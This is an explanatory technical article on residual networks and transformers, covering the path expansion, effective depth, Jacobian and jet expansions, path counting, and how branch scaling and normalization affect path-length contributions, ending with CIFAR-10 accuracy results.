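# Path expansion and effective depth in residual networks

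## Residual networks and the question of how far apart two components are

A residual network is a neural network in which each stage adds its result to its input and passes on the sum, whereas an ordinary network passes on only the result. He, Zhang and colleagues introduced the design for classifying images in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). The deepest network in their main test had 152 layers, and they tried networks of more than 1,000 layers on a smaller set of images. Today's large language models also use this design. Because each stage adds to its input, what an early layer computes can reach a much later layer without going through any layer in between. The distance between two parts of the network can therefore mean the number of layers stacked between them or the number of layers that information goes through on its way from one to the other, and these numbers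 can differ greatly.

### The residual block

The repeating unit is the residual block. It takes in a vector $x$ (a list of numbers), computes an update $f(x)$ of the same size, and puts out the sum:

$$y = x + f(x)$$

In the image networks of He and colleagues, $f$ consisted of two or three convolutional layers with nonlinear functions between them. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image. A link called the skip connection carries $x$ past these layers to the addition, and it usually has no weights.

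A plain stacked network, such as the earlier VGG image classifiers, has no such link. Each layer's output replaces its input, so three layers compute $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$, and the third layer receives only the second layer's output. The third block of a residual network instead receives $x$ plus the updates from the first two blocks.

Kaiming He and colleagues designed residual networks to fix a training problem. Beyond a certain depth, plain networks got worse as they got deeper, even on their training data, so overfitting could not be the reason. A deeper network can in principle copy a shallower one and have its extra layers pass their input on unchanged, but training did not find that solution. A residual block can pass its input on by having $f$ close to zero, which He and colleagues guessed would be easier to learn. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 image classes, their plain 34-layer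 network made more errors than their plain 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%). Adding skip connections barely changed the error rate at 18 layers (27.88%) but lowered it to 25.03% at 34 layers, so the deeper network became the more accurate one.

A network's nominal depth is the number of layers or blocks in its stack, so it depends on which of the two is counted. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) studies a 110-layer image network that has only 54 residual blocks, since each block contains more than one layer.

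### Transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are also residual networks. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each, its embedding. Each token position then has a running sum that starts as the embedding, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers exchange information. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector.

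Each transformer layer contains two residual blocks, an attention block and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron). Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write them as follows, with $h_l$ for the residual stream on entry to layer $l$:

$$\hat h_l = h_l + \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l))$$

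The attention block moves information between token positions. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head has four matrices. From the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ the head computes a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ is a score for how well the two match. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. In a model that predicts the next token, $j$ runs only over position $i$ and the positions before it. The head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by its output matrix $W_O$:

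$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

A head's queries and keys determine which positions it takes information from, while its value and output matrices determine what it copies and where in the stream it writes. Elhage and colleagues treat heads as independent units because each head adds its own result to the stream. Heads work with short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, so two heads can easily write to parts of the stream that do not overlap.

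The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

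The position of the normalization step matters when measuring how far apart two components are. Normalization rescales a vector to a standard size. The equations above use the pre-norm design, which normalizes the copy of the stream that goes into each block and leaves the stream itself unchanged. The original transformer was post-norm. It computed $\mathrm{Norm}(x + f(x))$, so every block rescaled the whole sum, including the contributions of earlier blocks. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved, for a simplified transformer before any training, that the post-norm design produces large gradients near the output. (A gradient is the rate at which the model's error changes as a weight or an activation changes.) They argued that this is why post-norm models need a warm-up phase of very small training steps. In their German–English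 translation test, a post-norm model scored about 34 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, with warm-up and 8.45 without it. Pre-norm models trained well without warm-up. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) records that pre-norm is now the standard. It leaves the skip connections without normalization, so the stream at any depth is exactly the embedding plus the sum of all the updates so far.

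A component is a unit whose connections one studies, and it can be a block, an attention head, an MLP layer or a learned feature.

### Paths and path length

Veit and colleagues proposed looking at a residual network as a collection of routes. Take three blocks, with input $y_0$ and output $y_3$. Substituting each block's equation into the next gives

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\Big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)\Big)$$

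At every block, data can go through $f$ or along the skip connection. A path is one such choice at every block, and its length is the number of blocks it passes through. Veit and colleagues label each path with a binary code, 1 for passing through a block and 0 for skipping it. Three blocks give eight paths:

| Code | Blocks the path passes through | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | 0 |
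| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 |
| 001 | 3 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 101 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 011 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 111 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |

A plain stack of three layers has only the path that goes through all three. Each added residual block doubles the number of paths, because every existing path can now go through the new block or around it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths. If each of the three blocks were a matrix, the output would be a sum of eight separate terms, one per path. With nonlinear blocks, the output generally doesn't split into one term per path, because $f_2$ acts on the sum $y_0 + f_1(y_0)$ as a whole.

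Even the path of length zero contributes to a transformer's predictions. It takes a token's embedding straight to the unembedding matrix, with no attention head or MLP on the way. Elhage and colleagues point out that this path can only express which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Anything that depends on earlier words in the text needs a path through at least one attention head.

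These definitions assume a single stream and plain addition, and some of the newest models have neither. In *Attention Residuals*, the Kimi Team (2026) object that a layer in the standard design receives only one blended sum and cannot pick out the output of a particular earlier layer. They instead give each layer learned weights over the earlier outputs, or over summaries of groups of them. Kimi (2026) built the 2.8-trillion-parameter model K3 on this scheme. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek-AI (2026) widened the stream into several parallel streams, which learned matrices mix at each step. A signal that skips a layer in this design still passes through a mixing matrix, so the skip connection no longer leaves its input unchanged. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of such multi-stream models, warns that most existing interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly.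 Most of the research on path length concerns single-stream models.

### Two ways to measure distance

Layers 2 and 40 of a deep pre-norm transformer have a layer gap of 38, the difference between their indices. In a plain stack, layer 2's output would have to pass through 37 transformations before reaching layer 40. In the transformer, layer 2 adds its output to the stream, and that output is still one of the terms in the sum that layer 40 reads. If each layer counts as a single block, there are $2^{37}$ paths from layer 2 to layer 40, about 137 billion, ranging from one that skips all 37 layers in between to one that passes through all of them. This raises the question of whether path length is a better measure of how far apart two components are than the layer gap.

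The shortest path is not a useful measure of distance, because skip connections directly link every pair of layers and would therefore make them all neighbors. Path length is informative only if we also know how much each path carries, and the existence of a direct path is weak evidence of that. Layer 40's matrices may not pick up the directions that layer 2 wrote in, or a layer in between may have cancelled what layer 2 wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this. The stream also tends to grow with depth, so after normalization an early contribution makes up a smaller share of a late layer's input. Direct effects over long gaps do occur, however. When Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the input of later layers in Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, the pairs that interacted were not necessarily close together.

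A measure of distance between components would be useful for several reasons. It would help identify parts of a network that barely affect one another, which are natural candidates for separate study. Distance also bears on how many sequential steps a computation takes. A transformer passes through its layers only once when computing a token, so its depth limits the number of steps, but a computation that runs along short paths uses far fewer. Distance also matters for finding abstractions. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth (2021) suggests that for most physical systems, the information relevant "far away" is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, and that these small summaries are the concepts people use. Looking for such summaries inside a network requires first defining what counts as far away in it.

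Several kinds of evidence bear on path length, and they measure different things. Algebra gives the number of paths of each length but not their importance. With assumptions about the size of each block's update, one can calculate how much paths of each length should contribute. Gradients measure how strongly a small change at one end of a path affects the other end, but not the effect of a large change. Deleting a layer tests whether the network can work without it, but the network may still work because other layers compensate. The weights show which components could communicate directly, not whether they do so on a given text. Experiments that isolate particular paths come closer to showing which paths the network uses, though only for the behavior under study. Tasks that need several steps in sequence test whether a model uses long paths when short ones should not be enough.

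Researchers have used the phrase "effective depth" for results of more than one of these kinds, so a figure for it means little unless the reader knows what was measured. Gahtan (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, defines it as a single number that summarizes how quickly the stream at one layer stops resembling the stream at another as the gap between them grows. Even if every layer wrote at right angles to all the others, the reference value for a model with $L$ layers would be $2L/(L+1)$, which is 1.94 for 32 layers, 1.98 for 80, and always below 2. The value was lower still in fifteen of the sixteen language models that Gahtan measured. Gahtan rejects the conclusion that a language model needs only two layers, because a running sum changes slowly by its nature and most of the remaining shortfall comes from layers whose updates resemble one another. Veit and colleagues measured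 gradients in their 110-layer image network and found that most of the gradient came from paths 10 to 34 layers long. Their result describes path length, while Gahtan's describes similarity, so neither can confirm or refute the other.

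## What the path expansion gets exactly right and what it approximates

### Linear blocks

If every block is linear, a residual network equals the sum of its paths exactly. Suppose the stream holds a single number $x$, the first block multiplies its input by $b$, and the second multiplies its input by $a$. With the skip connections, the first block puts out $(1+b)x$ and the second puts out $(1+a)(1+b)x$. Multiplying out the brackets gives

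$$(1+a)(1+b) = 1 + a + b + ab$$

The term 1 corresponds to the path that skips both blocks, $a$ and $b$ to the paths through only one block, and $ab$ to the path through both. This step, the path expansion, turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path.

In a real network the stream holds a vector, so matrices replace the numbers and their order matters:

$$(I+A_2)(I+A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1$$

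$I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. There is no term $A_1A_2$, because no path goes through block 2 before block 1. Deleting block 2 removes $A_2$ and $A_2A_1$ and leaves the other two terms as they were. With $L$ blocks there is one term for each of the $2^L$ paths. In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) use this linear case as the model for what they attempt with real networks. Each path in the linear case is a separate function with its own matrix, and they suggest using the size of that matrix to measure how important the path is across all inputs.

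### The unraveled view

Veit and colleagues applied the same idea to nonlinear image networks and called the result the unraveled view. Two blocks with input $x$ give

$$y_2 = x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big)$$

The path expansion contains the input once for each path, so one can draw the network as a tree with a separate route for every path. All copies of a block share the same weights, and the tree computes exactly the same function as the original network.

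A small example shows how far its output can be from a sum of four path functions. Take $f_1(x) = -2x$ and let $f_2$ be ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For the input 1, block 1 puts out $1 - 2 = -1$. Block 2 adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, so the network's output is $-1$. Summing over paths as if $f_2$ acted on each part separately gives a different answer:

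$$x + f_1(x) + f_2(x) + f_2(f_1(x)) = 1 - 2 + 1 + 0 = 0$$

The same example shows that the effect of cutting a path can depend on which other paths are intact. If each path gets its own copy of the input, the output is $x_a + f_1(x_b) + f_2(x_c + f_1(x_d))$, with all four copies equal to 1. Setting $x_c$ to 0 cuts the path that passes through block 2 only, and the output stays at $-1$. Setting $x_d$ to 0 cuts the path through both blocks, and the output rises to 0. Setting both to 0 leaves the output at $-1$. If the paths were independent, cutting both would raise the output by 1, the sum of the separate effects.

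*The residual expansion*, a forum post about transformer circuits, writes a transformer's output as the input, plus every component applied to the input, plus every pair of components applied in sequence, and so on. A commenter objected that an MLP applied to a sum does not equal the sum of the MLP applied to each part. The author agreed, and asked what the unraveled view is good for if the output isn't the sum of the paths. The commenter replied that researchers can still intervene on single paths in the tree to find out which ones a behavior depends on. Another participant suggested that networks might be close to linear, which would make the error small, and cited the fact that merging models works fairly well. That is weak evidence, because merging models shows how a network responds to changes in its weights, not whether its blocks act separately on the parts of a sum.

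The running sum of updates is exact for the forward pass, but it has one term per block:

$$y_n = x + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(y_{i-1})$$

As Chen and colleagues note, the number of these terms grows only linearly with depth. Each block's input is a sum of the same kind, so one can treat each earlier output in it as a connection. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts connections this way and gets 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 for a small transformer. The same count gives 1,540 connections for the 54-block network of Veit and colleagues, which has about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ paths.

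### Derivatives expand exactly

The derivative of a function at a point is a linear map, even if the function is not linear. For a function of vectors this map is a matrix, the Jacobian, which gives the change in each output number per unit of small change in each input number. By the chain rule, the network's Jacobian is a product with one factor per block:

$$J = \big(I + f_n'(y_{n-1})\big)\cdots\big(I + f_2'(y_1)\big)\big(I + f_1'(y_0)\big)$$

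The derivative of a residual network with $n$ blocks is the product of the factors $1 + f_i'$, which expands into exactly $2^n$ terms, one per path. In a two-block example, $f_1(x) = -2x$, $f_2(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the input is 1. Then $f_1' = -2$, and block 2 receives $1 - 2 = -1$, where ReLU is flat, so $f_2' = 0$. The four terms are 1, $-2$, 0 and 0, and they add up to $-1$. This is correct, because the network computes $-x$ for any positive input. Differentiating the four path functions separately gives $1 - 2 + 1 + 0 = 0$, which is wrong because it uses the slope of $f_2$ at 1, although block 2 receives $-1$.

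The slopes depend on what each block receives, and that depends on all the paths leading to it. For the input $-1$, block 2 receives $+1$, its slope is 1, and the terms become 1, $-2$, 1 and $-2$, which sum to $-2$. Each input therefore has its own expansion. The terms describe how the output responds to a small change in the input, and they need not add up to the output itself. In this example they do, once multiplied by the input ($-1 \times 1 = -1$ and $-2 \times -1 = 2$), because the network is piecewise linear and has no constant terms. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) maps a real language model's computation on one input sequence to an equivalent linear system that reconstructs the predicted output embedding. That system is specific to the input sequence, so an exact linear description of one computation does not describe the whole model.

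Researchers can sort the Jacobian's terms into groups without listing them. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) divides a transformer layer with attention Jacobian $A$ and MLP Jacobian $M$ into four parts:

$$(I+M)(I+A) = I + A + M + MA$$

Across many layers, the method compares the full sensitivity with the sensitivity when attention updates, MLP updates, or both are held fixed. Adding and subtracting these values separates the contributions of paths that skip every block, use only attention, use only MLPs, or use both in any order. The partition is exact, but it doesn't measure path length, since a path through one attention block and a path through forty both count as attention-only.

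The Jacobian expansion can also include normalization. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) derives the Jacobian of a pre-norm attention block as an identity term plus a sum over heads, with the sum multiplied by the Jacobian of the normalization step. This factor can rotate and rescale a small change in the input before it reaches the heads.

### The Residual Expansion Theorem

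Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, expand the output itself, by treating the blocks' updates as small. They multiply every update by a number $\lambda$, the branch scale, so that block $i$ computes $z + \lambda F_i(z)$. Their Residual Expansion Theorem gives the output of $n$ such blocks as

$$z + \lambda \sum_{i} F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F_j'(z)F_i(z) + O(\lambda^3)$$

where $O(\lambda^3)$ stands for an error that shrinks at least as fast as $\lambda^3$ when $\lambda$ goes to zero. The proof adds one block at a time. If $X$ is the output of the first $n-1$ blocks, a Taylor expansion of the next update around $z$ gives

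$$\lambda F_n(X) = \lambda F_n(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<n} F_n'(z)F_i(z) + O(\lambda^3)$$

The first part joins the single-block terms and the second joins the two-block terms.

A two-block term applies the Jacobian of block $j$, taken at the original input $z$, to the update from block $i$. Dherin and Munn stress that this is a linear approximation, not the composition $F_j(F_i(z))$, which would feed only block $i$'s update into block $j$. In the ReLU example, $F_2'(1)F_1(1) = 1 \times (-2) = -2$, but $F_2(F_1(1)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2) = 0$.

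The theorem is a series in $\lambda$, and it can fail when $\lambda$ is not small. For the same example, the series gives $1 - \lambda - 2\lambda^2$, which is exact when $\lambda$ is below ½. Above ½, block 2 receives a negative number and the true output is $1 - 2\lambda$. An ordinary residual network has $\lambda = 1$, where the series gives $-2$ instead of the correct $-1$. The series fails because ReLU has a corner at zero, and a Taylor expansion on one side of the corner does not determine the function on the other side.

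Smooth functions cause a different difficulty. Let $F_1(z) = z$ and $F_2(z) = z^2$. The output of the two blocks is

$$z + \lambda(z + z^2) + 2\lambda^2z^2 + \lambda^3z^2$$

The last term has three factors of $\lambda$ in a network with only two blocks. Block 1's update enters it twice, because block 2 squares its input, so the term corresponds to no path. A term's order in $\lambda$ is therefore not always a path length. Dherin and Munn call the higher orders much harder to interpret because they involve higher derivatives of the blocks. They give the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$ only as a lower bound on the number of terms of order $k$. They present the theorem as a proof that a residual network is an ensemble of shallower models. The theorem supports that description when updates are small, but beyond first order the ensemble's members use linearized blocks rather than the original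 ones.

### Jet expansions

The method of Chen and colleagues needs no branch scale. It uses jets, which are Taylor polynomials treated as functions. A jet of order 0 is a function's value at a chosen base point, and a jet of order 1 adds the slope. When a block receives a sum $x_1 + x_2$, the method expands the block around $x_1$ and around $x_2$ separately, then combines the results with weights that add up to one:

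$$f(x_1+x_2) \approx w_1\big[f(x_1) + f'(x_1)x_2\big] + w_2\big[f(x_2) + f'(x_2)x_1\big]$$

Each bracket then counts as part of a different path. Repeating this at every block and at the final decoding step gives $2^L$ paths plus a remainder, defined as whatever the paths leave out. The paths and the remainder always sum to the network's output, so how well the paths alone approximate that output depends on the size of the remainder.

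In *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, a later version of the work, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove that a residual network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU has an exact first-order expansion. In the running example, block 2 receives $x_1 = 1$ from the skip connection and $x_2 = -2$ from block 1. The two brackets are $-1$ and 0, and the true value is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, so an exact expansion needs weights of 0 and 1. Equal weights give $-0.5$. Choosing the right weights requires knowing the sign of $x_1 + x_2$, so the interaction between the paths is still present in the weights.

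With other nonlinearities, the remainder generally does not vanish as the order of the jets increases, because the base points need not lie near the block's actual input. Chen and colleagues therefore describe jet expansions as a way of rewriting a computation rather than an approximation in the strict sense. In tests on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models with 100 sentences, the expansions' logits often had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the models' own, meaning that the two logit vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. But those expansions used either one base point or one per block, so the result does not show that the remainder is small for the full set of $2^L$ paths.

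Short paths can also be evaluated over a whole vocabulary. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, the path through MLP 6 favored the ending "-ing", and removing that MLP lowered the corresponding logit by 14.61. So paths that are not exact parts of the output can still indicate what a component does. However, removing an MLP cuts every path through it, so this test confirms the role of the MLP, not of the short path alone.

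### Attention-only transformers with frozen attention

There is one important case in which a transformer's output does split exactly into paths. Take a model with attention heads and skip connections but no MLPs or normalization, run it on a text, and record the attention weights. Let $X$ be the stream at the start, with one row per token position, let $A$ be a head's recorded attention weights, and let $W$ be the product of its value and output matrices. The head adds $AXW$ to the stream. Two layers with one head each then give

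$$X + A_1XW_1 + A_2XW_2 + A_2A_1XW_1W_2$$

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved the general version in a study of how stacked attention layers make token vectors alike. At each layer, a path goes through one head or skips the layer. The path's term is $X$ multiplied on the left by the attention matrices of the heads it uses and on the right by their weight matrices. Unlike the weight matrices, the attention matrices depend on the text, and Dong and colleagues point out that paths can interact through them. Constant terms (biases) add up to a single extra term that does not depend on the number of layers or heads.

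Elhage and colleagues derived the same structure and credited Dong and colleagues with finding it earlier. They extend the expansion to the logits and use a thought experiment to show in what sense it is exact. The model runs once to record its attention patterns, then again with those patterns held fixed. With attention frozen, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and the paths sum to the original output on the recorded text. Changing the text or removing an early head may change the real model's attention patterns, but not the frozen model's. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* uses derivatives to split a small change in a head's output into a part from changed attention weights and a part from changed values. Freezing attention keeps only the part from the values.

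This limits what path length means. The query and the key that determine an attention score both come from the stream, so earlier heads can affect both. With 12 heads in the first layer, the query and the key each have 13 terms, and a second-layer score is a sum of 169 products. The softmax then combines the scores nonlinearly. None of this computation adds to path length in the expansion of the output. Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. These heads rely on a head in an earlier layer to find the right position, but the copied token still travels along a path of length one. Path length counts the heads that the copied information passes through, which can be fewer than the steps the model needed to determine what to copy.

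### What MLPs and normalization break

The path expansion cannot pass exactly through an MLP's nonlinear function, but it can still be used before and after that function. Elhage and colleagues show that in a one-layer model, the input to each MLP neuron is the sum of a direct term from the token embedding and one term per head. Ignoring normalization, the activations of neurons in the last MLP affect the logits linearly. In deeper models, the expansion is exact from one layer of neurons to the next if the earlier neurons' activations are taken as given, but it cannot pass exactly through both layers. This restriction is serious because, by Elhage and colleagues' count, MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

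Normalization poses a separate problem because it divides by a quantity that depends on the whole stream. Suppose it simply divides a vector by its length. If the embedding contributes $(3, 0)$ and a block adds $(0, 4)$, the length is 5 and the normalized vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Normalizing the two parts separately and adding the results would give $(1, 1)$. Removing the block's update would raise the embedding's contribution from 0.6 to 1, even though the embedding had not changed. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out, arguing that it merges into the neighboring weights up to a variable scale. Dong and colleagues also absorb it into the weights, which then depend on the input. Batch normalization, which the image networks of Veit and colleagues use, is easier to handle because it uses fixed averages after training and so folds into the weights completely.

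A model with MLPs and normalization can still have an exact expansion for one recorded input if enough of it is frozen. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in diffusion models, fixes the attention weights and the normalization denominators at their recorded values. It replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a substitute that approximates the MLP with more interpretable features, and adds a stored correction for the transcoder's error. These corrections guarantee that the replacement matches the original blocks on the recorded input, so the match is not evidence that the replacement behaves like the original on other inputs.

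### Counting paths

Path counts are easy to calculate, but they depend on what one counts as a unit. In an attention-only model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, a path of length $l$ chooses which $l$ layers to use and then one head in each. Dong and colleagues give the number of such paths as

$$\binom{L}{l}H^l$$

A network with $L$ layers of $H$ heads has $(H+1)^L$ paths in total, because each path either goes through one of the $H$ heads in a layer or skips the layer. A path picked at random therefore passes through any given layer with probability $H/(H+1)$, and the mean length is $LH/(H+1)$. For 12 layers of 12 heads, there are $13^{12}$ paths, about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$, with a mean length of about 11.1. Treating each layer as a single unit gives $2^{12}$ paths with a mean length of 6.

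One can also divide the heads further. A head whose value vectors have 64 numbers is a sum of 64 smaller heads, each of which copies a single number with the same attention pattern. Twelve layers of 12 such heads contain 768 small heads per layer. All three ways of counting describe the same network:

| Unit | Number of paths | Mean length | Share of paths that use all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
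| Whole layer | 4,096 | 6 | 0.02% |
| Attention head | $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ | 11.1 | 38% |
| One-number piece of a head | $4.3 \times 10^{34}$ | 11.98 | 98% |

The typical path is therefore either half as long as the network is deep or nearly as long, depending on the unit counted. Veit and colleagues counted whole blocks. In their 54-block network, path lengths follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 27, and more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. These figures are correct, but they would be the same for a network with random weights. Dong and colleagues compared transformer designs and found the strongest concentration on long paths in GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. They suggested that such models may be less efficient. But their distributions also follow from the architecture alone, in this case the numbers of layers and heads, so they cannot show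 which paths a trained model uses.

Under frozen attention, the pieces of a head add up to the head, and the heads add up to the layer's update. Dividing a layer into parallel pieces therefore doesn't change the combined contribution of all paths of a given length. This contribution is the same for all three rows of the table, even though the number of paths differs enormously. Showing that a network relies on short paths requires measuring or calculating the size of these combined contributions.

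## Calculating how much each path length contributes

A few simplifying assumptions make it possible to calculate how much each path contributes in a network whose weights are still random. The results differ greatly from what counting paths suggests.

### A model of an untrained network

The following model is an illustration, simpler than any real network. Each block multiplies the stream by a random matrix $W_l$ and a fixed scale $s_l$:

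$$x_l = x_{l-1} + s_l W_l x_{l-1}$$

The matrices are independent, average to zero, and preserve a vector's squared length on average. With two blocks and an input of length 1, the output is

$$x_2 = x_0 + s_1W_1x_0 + s_2W_2x_0 + s_1s_2W_2W_1x_0$$

The squared length of a sum equals the squared lengths of its parts plus twice the dot product of every pair. Any two paths differ in at least one block, and the matrix of that block appears only once in their dot product, so the dot product averages to zero. What remains is

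$$\mathbb{E}\|x_2\|^2 = 1 + s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_1^2s_2^2 = (1+s_1^2)(1+s_2^2)$$

Each path contributes the product of $s_l^2$ over the blocks it passes through. The paths through block $l$ together make up a share $s_l^2/(1+s_l^2)$ of the total. If we draw a path with probability proportional to its contribution, this share is the probability that the path passes through block $l$, and the sum of these probabilities over all blocks is the mean path length.

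The image network of Veit and colleagues has 54 blocks. With no scaling ($s_l = 1$), every probability is ½ and the mean path length is 27, as in a plain count of paths. The mean is also 27 in a post-norm network of this size, because rescaling the whole sum after each block shrinks every path by the same factor.

Pre-norm networks give a much smaller number. Each block receives a vector of standard size, so updates have about the same size at every depth while the stream keeps growing. If the updates are independent and the embedding is as large as one update, the stream's squared length on entry to block $l$ is $l$ times that of an update. Then $s_l^2 = 1/l$, the probability is $1/(l+1)$, and the mean path length is

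$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{55} \approx 3.6$$

This sum grows like the logarithm of depth, reaching only 6.5 for 1,000 blocks. Multiplying every update by $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of blocks, brings the mean down to about 1 at any depth.

In the pre-norm case of this model, paths across the same layer gap are shorter on average late in the network than early in it. Counting each layer as one block, a path from layer 2 to layer 40 passes through a weighted average of 2.4 of the 37 layers in between. From layer 42 to layer 80, the gap is the same but the average is 0.6. The direct path, which skips all 37 layers, accounts for 7.5% of the expected squared length in the first case and 54% in the second.

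### Adding sizes instead of squared sizes

Squared sizes add up when contributions point in unrelated directions. If they all pointed the same way, their sizes would add instead, and the probability of passing through block $l$ would be $s_l/(1+s_l)$. The same rule applies if one wants the total size of all path contributions before any of them cancel. The mean path lengths for 54 blocks are:

| Scale of each update relative to the stream | Squared sizes added | Sizes added |
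|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling, or post-norm) | 27 | 27 |
| $1/\sqrt{l}$ (pre-norm) | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| $1/\sqrt{54}$ | 0.98 | 6.5 |
| $1/54$ | 0.02 | 0.98 |

For the pre-norm network, the result differs nearly threefold depending on the rule used to add paths. The gap widens with depth, and at 1,000 blocks the two rules give 6.5 and 56.

However, the figure of 10.2 comes from adding sizes as if the contributions were aligned, while assuming that the stream grows as if the updates were independent. If the updates were aligned, the stream would grow in proportion to $l$ rather than $\sqrt{l}$. The scale would then be $1/l$, and adding sizes would give 3.6 again. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that the stream's length can grow about linearly with the number of layers early in training, when layer outputs point in roughly the same direction as the embedding.

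Which rule fits an untrained network depends on whether its blocks end in a ReLU or have another matrix after it. *How to Start Training* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2018) proved that in certain random ReLU networks, the mean squared length grows exponentially with the sum of the blocks' scales. If the updates were independent and averaged to zero, the growth would depend on the sum of the squared scales instead, so the updates must partly align with the stream. One source of alignment is that ReLU outputs are never negative, so blocks that end in ReLU all push the stream partly in the same direction. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.32 between the average updates of any two layers in such networks. A second matrix after the ReLU, as in a transformer's MLP, turned each layer's average update in a different random direction and brought the correlation to zero. Adding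 squared sizes is therefore the better rule for untrained transformer MLP blocks.

Everett also applied the path expansion to the Jacobian of a random 48-block pre-norm network and found that short paths dominated. The mean path length depended only on the size of the update relative to the skip connection. A path through $k$ blocks is multiplied by this ratio $k$ times, so a small change in the ratio has a large effect on long paths.

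### Batch normalization and the identity function

The pre-norm calculation closely matches an earlier result for image networks. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, showed that with batch normalization and random weights, the variance of the stream entering block $l$ is about $l$. The block's update supplies only $1/(l+1)$ of the output variance, the same fraction as in the illustration. Most blocks in a deep network therefore start out close to the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Without normalization, the variance doubles at every block, and the update and the skip connection contribute equally.

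De and Smith argued that this shrinking of the updates makes very deep networks trainable. To test the idea, they removed batch normalization and put a single learnable multiplier at the end of each block's update. They trained image classifiers of 16, 100 and 1,000 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Training failed at 100 and 1,000 layers when the multiplier started at 1. Starting it at one over the square root of the number of blocks gave 94.2% accuracy at both depths, compared with 94.7% and 94.6% with batch normalization.

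A further test divided each block's whole output by $\sqrt2$. This stops the variance from doubling, but the update and the skip connection still contribute equally, so the mean path length in the illustration stays at half the number of blocks. These networks reached only 88.9% at 100 layers and failed to train at 1,000, so keeping the stream at a stable size was not enough. The result supports the view that very deep networks need to start out dominated by short paths, although the test changed the training signal as well as the path lengths.

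### Experiments with branch scaling

Dherin and Munn reached a similar prescription by expanding a residual network in powers of the branch scale $\lambda$. With $n$ blocks, there are about $n^k/k!$ terms of order $k$ when $k$ is small compared with $n$. If the terms are similar in size and their sizes add, $\lambda = 1/n$ makes their total about $1/k!$ at any depth, while $\lambda = 1/\sqrt n$ makes it about $n^{k/2}/k!$, which grows with depth. If the terms are independent and random, their squared sizes add instead, and the total at $\lambda = 1/\sqrt n$ is only about $1/\sqrt{k!}$, which does not grow with depth, as Everett's version of the argument implies.

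Dherin and Munn trained networks with both scalings on CIFAR-10 and obtained these test accuracies:

| Network | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=1$, batch normalization | 90.0% | 89.02% | 88.33% |
| $\lambda=1$, no normalization | 85.19% | failed | failed |
| $\lambda=1/n$, no normalization | 87.87% | 87.53% | 81.52% |
| $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$, no normalization | 88.0% | 89.02% | 86.82% |

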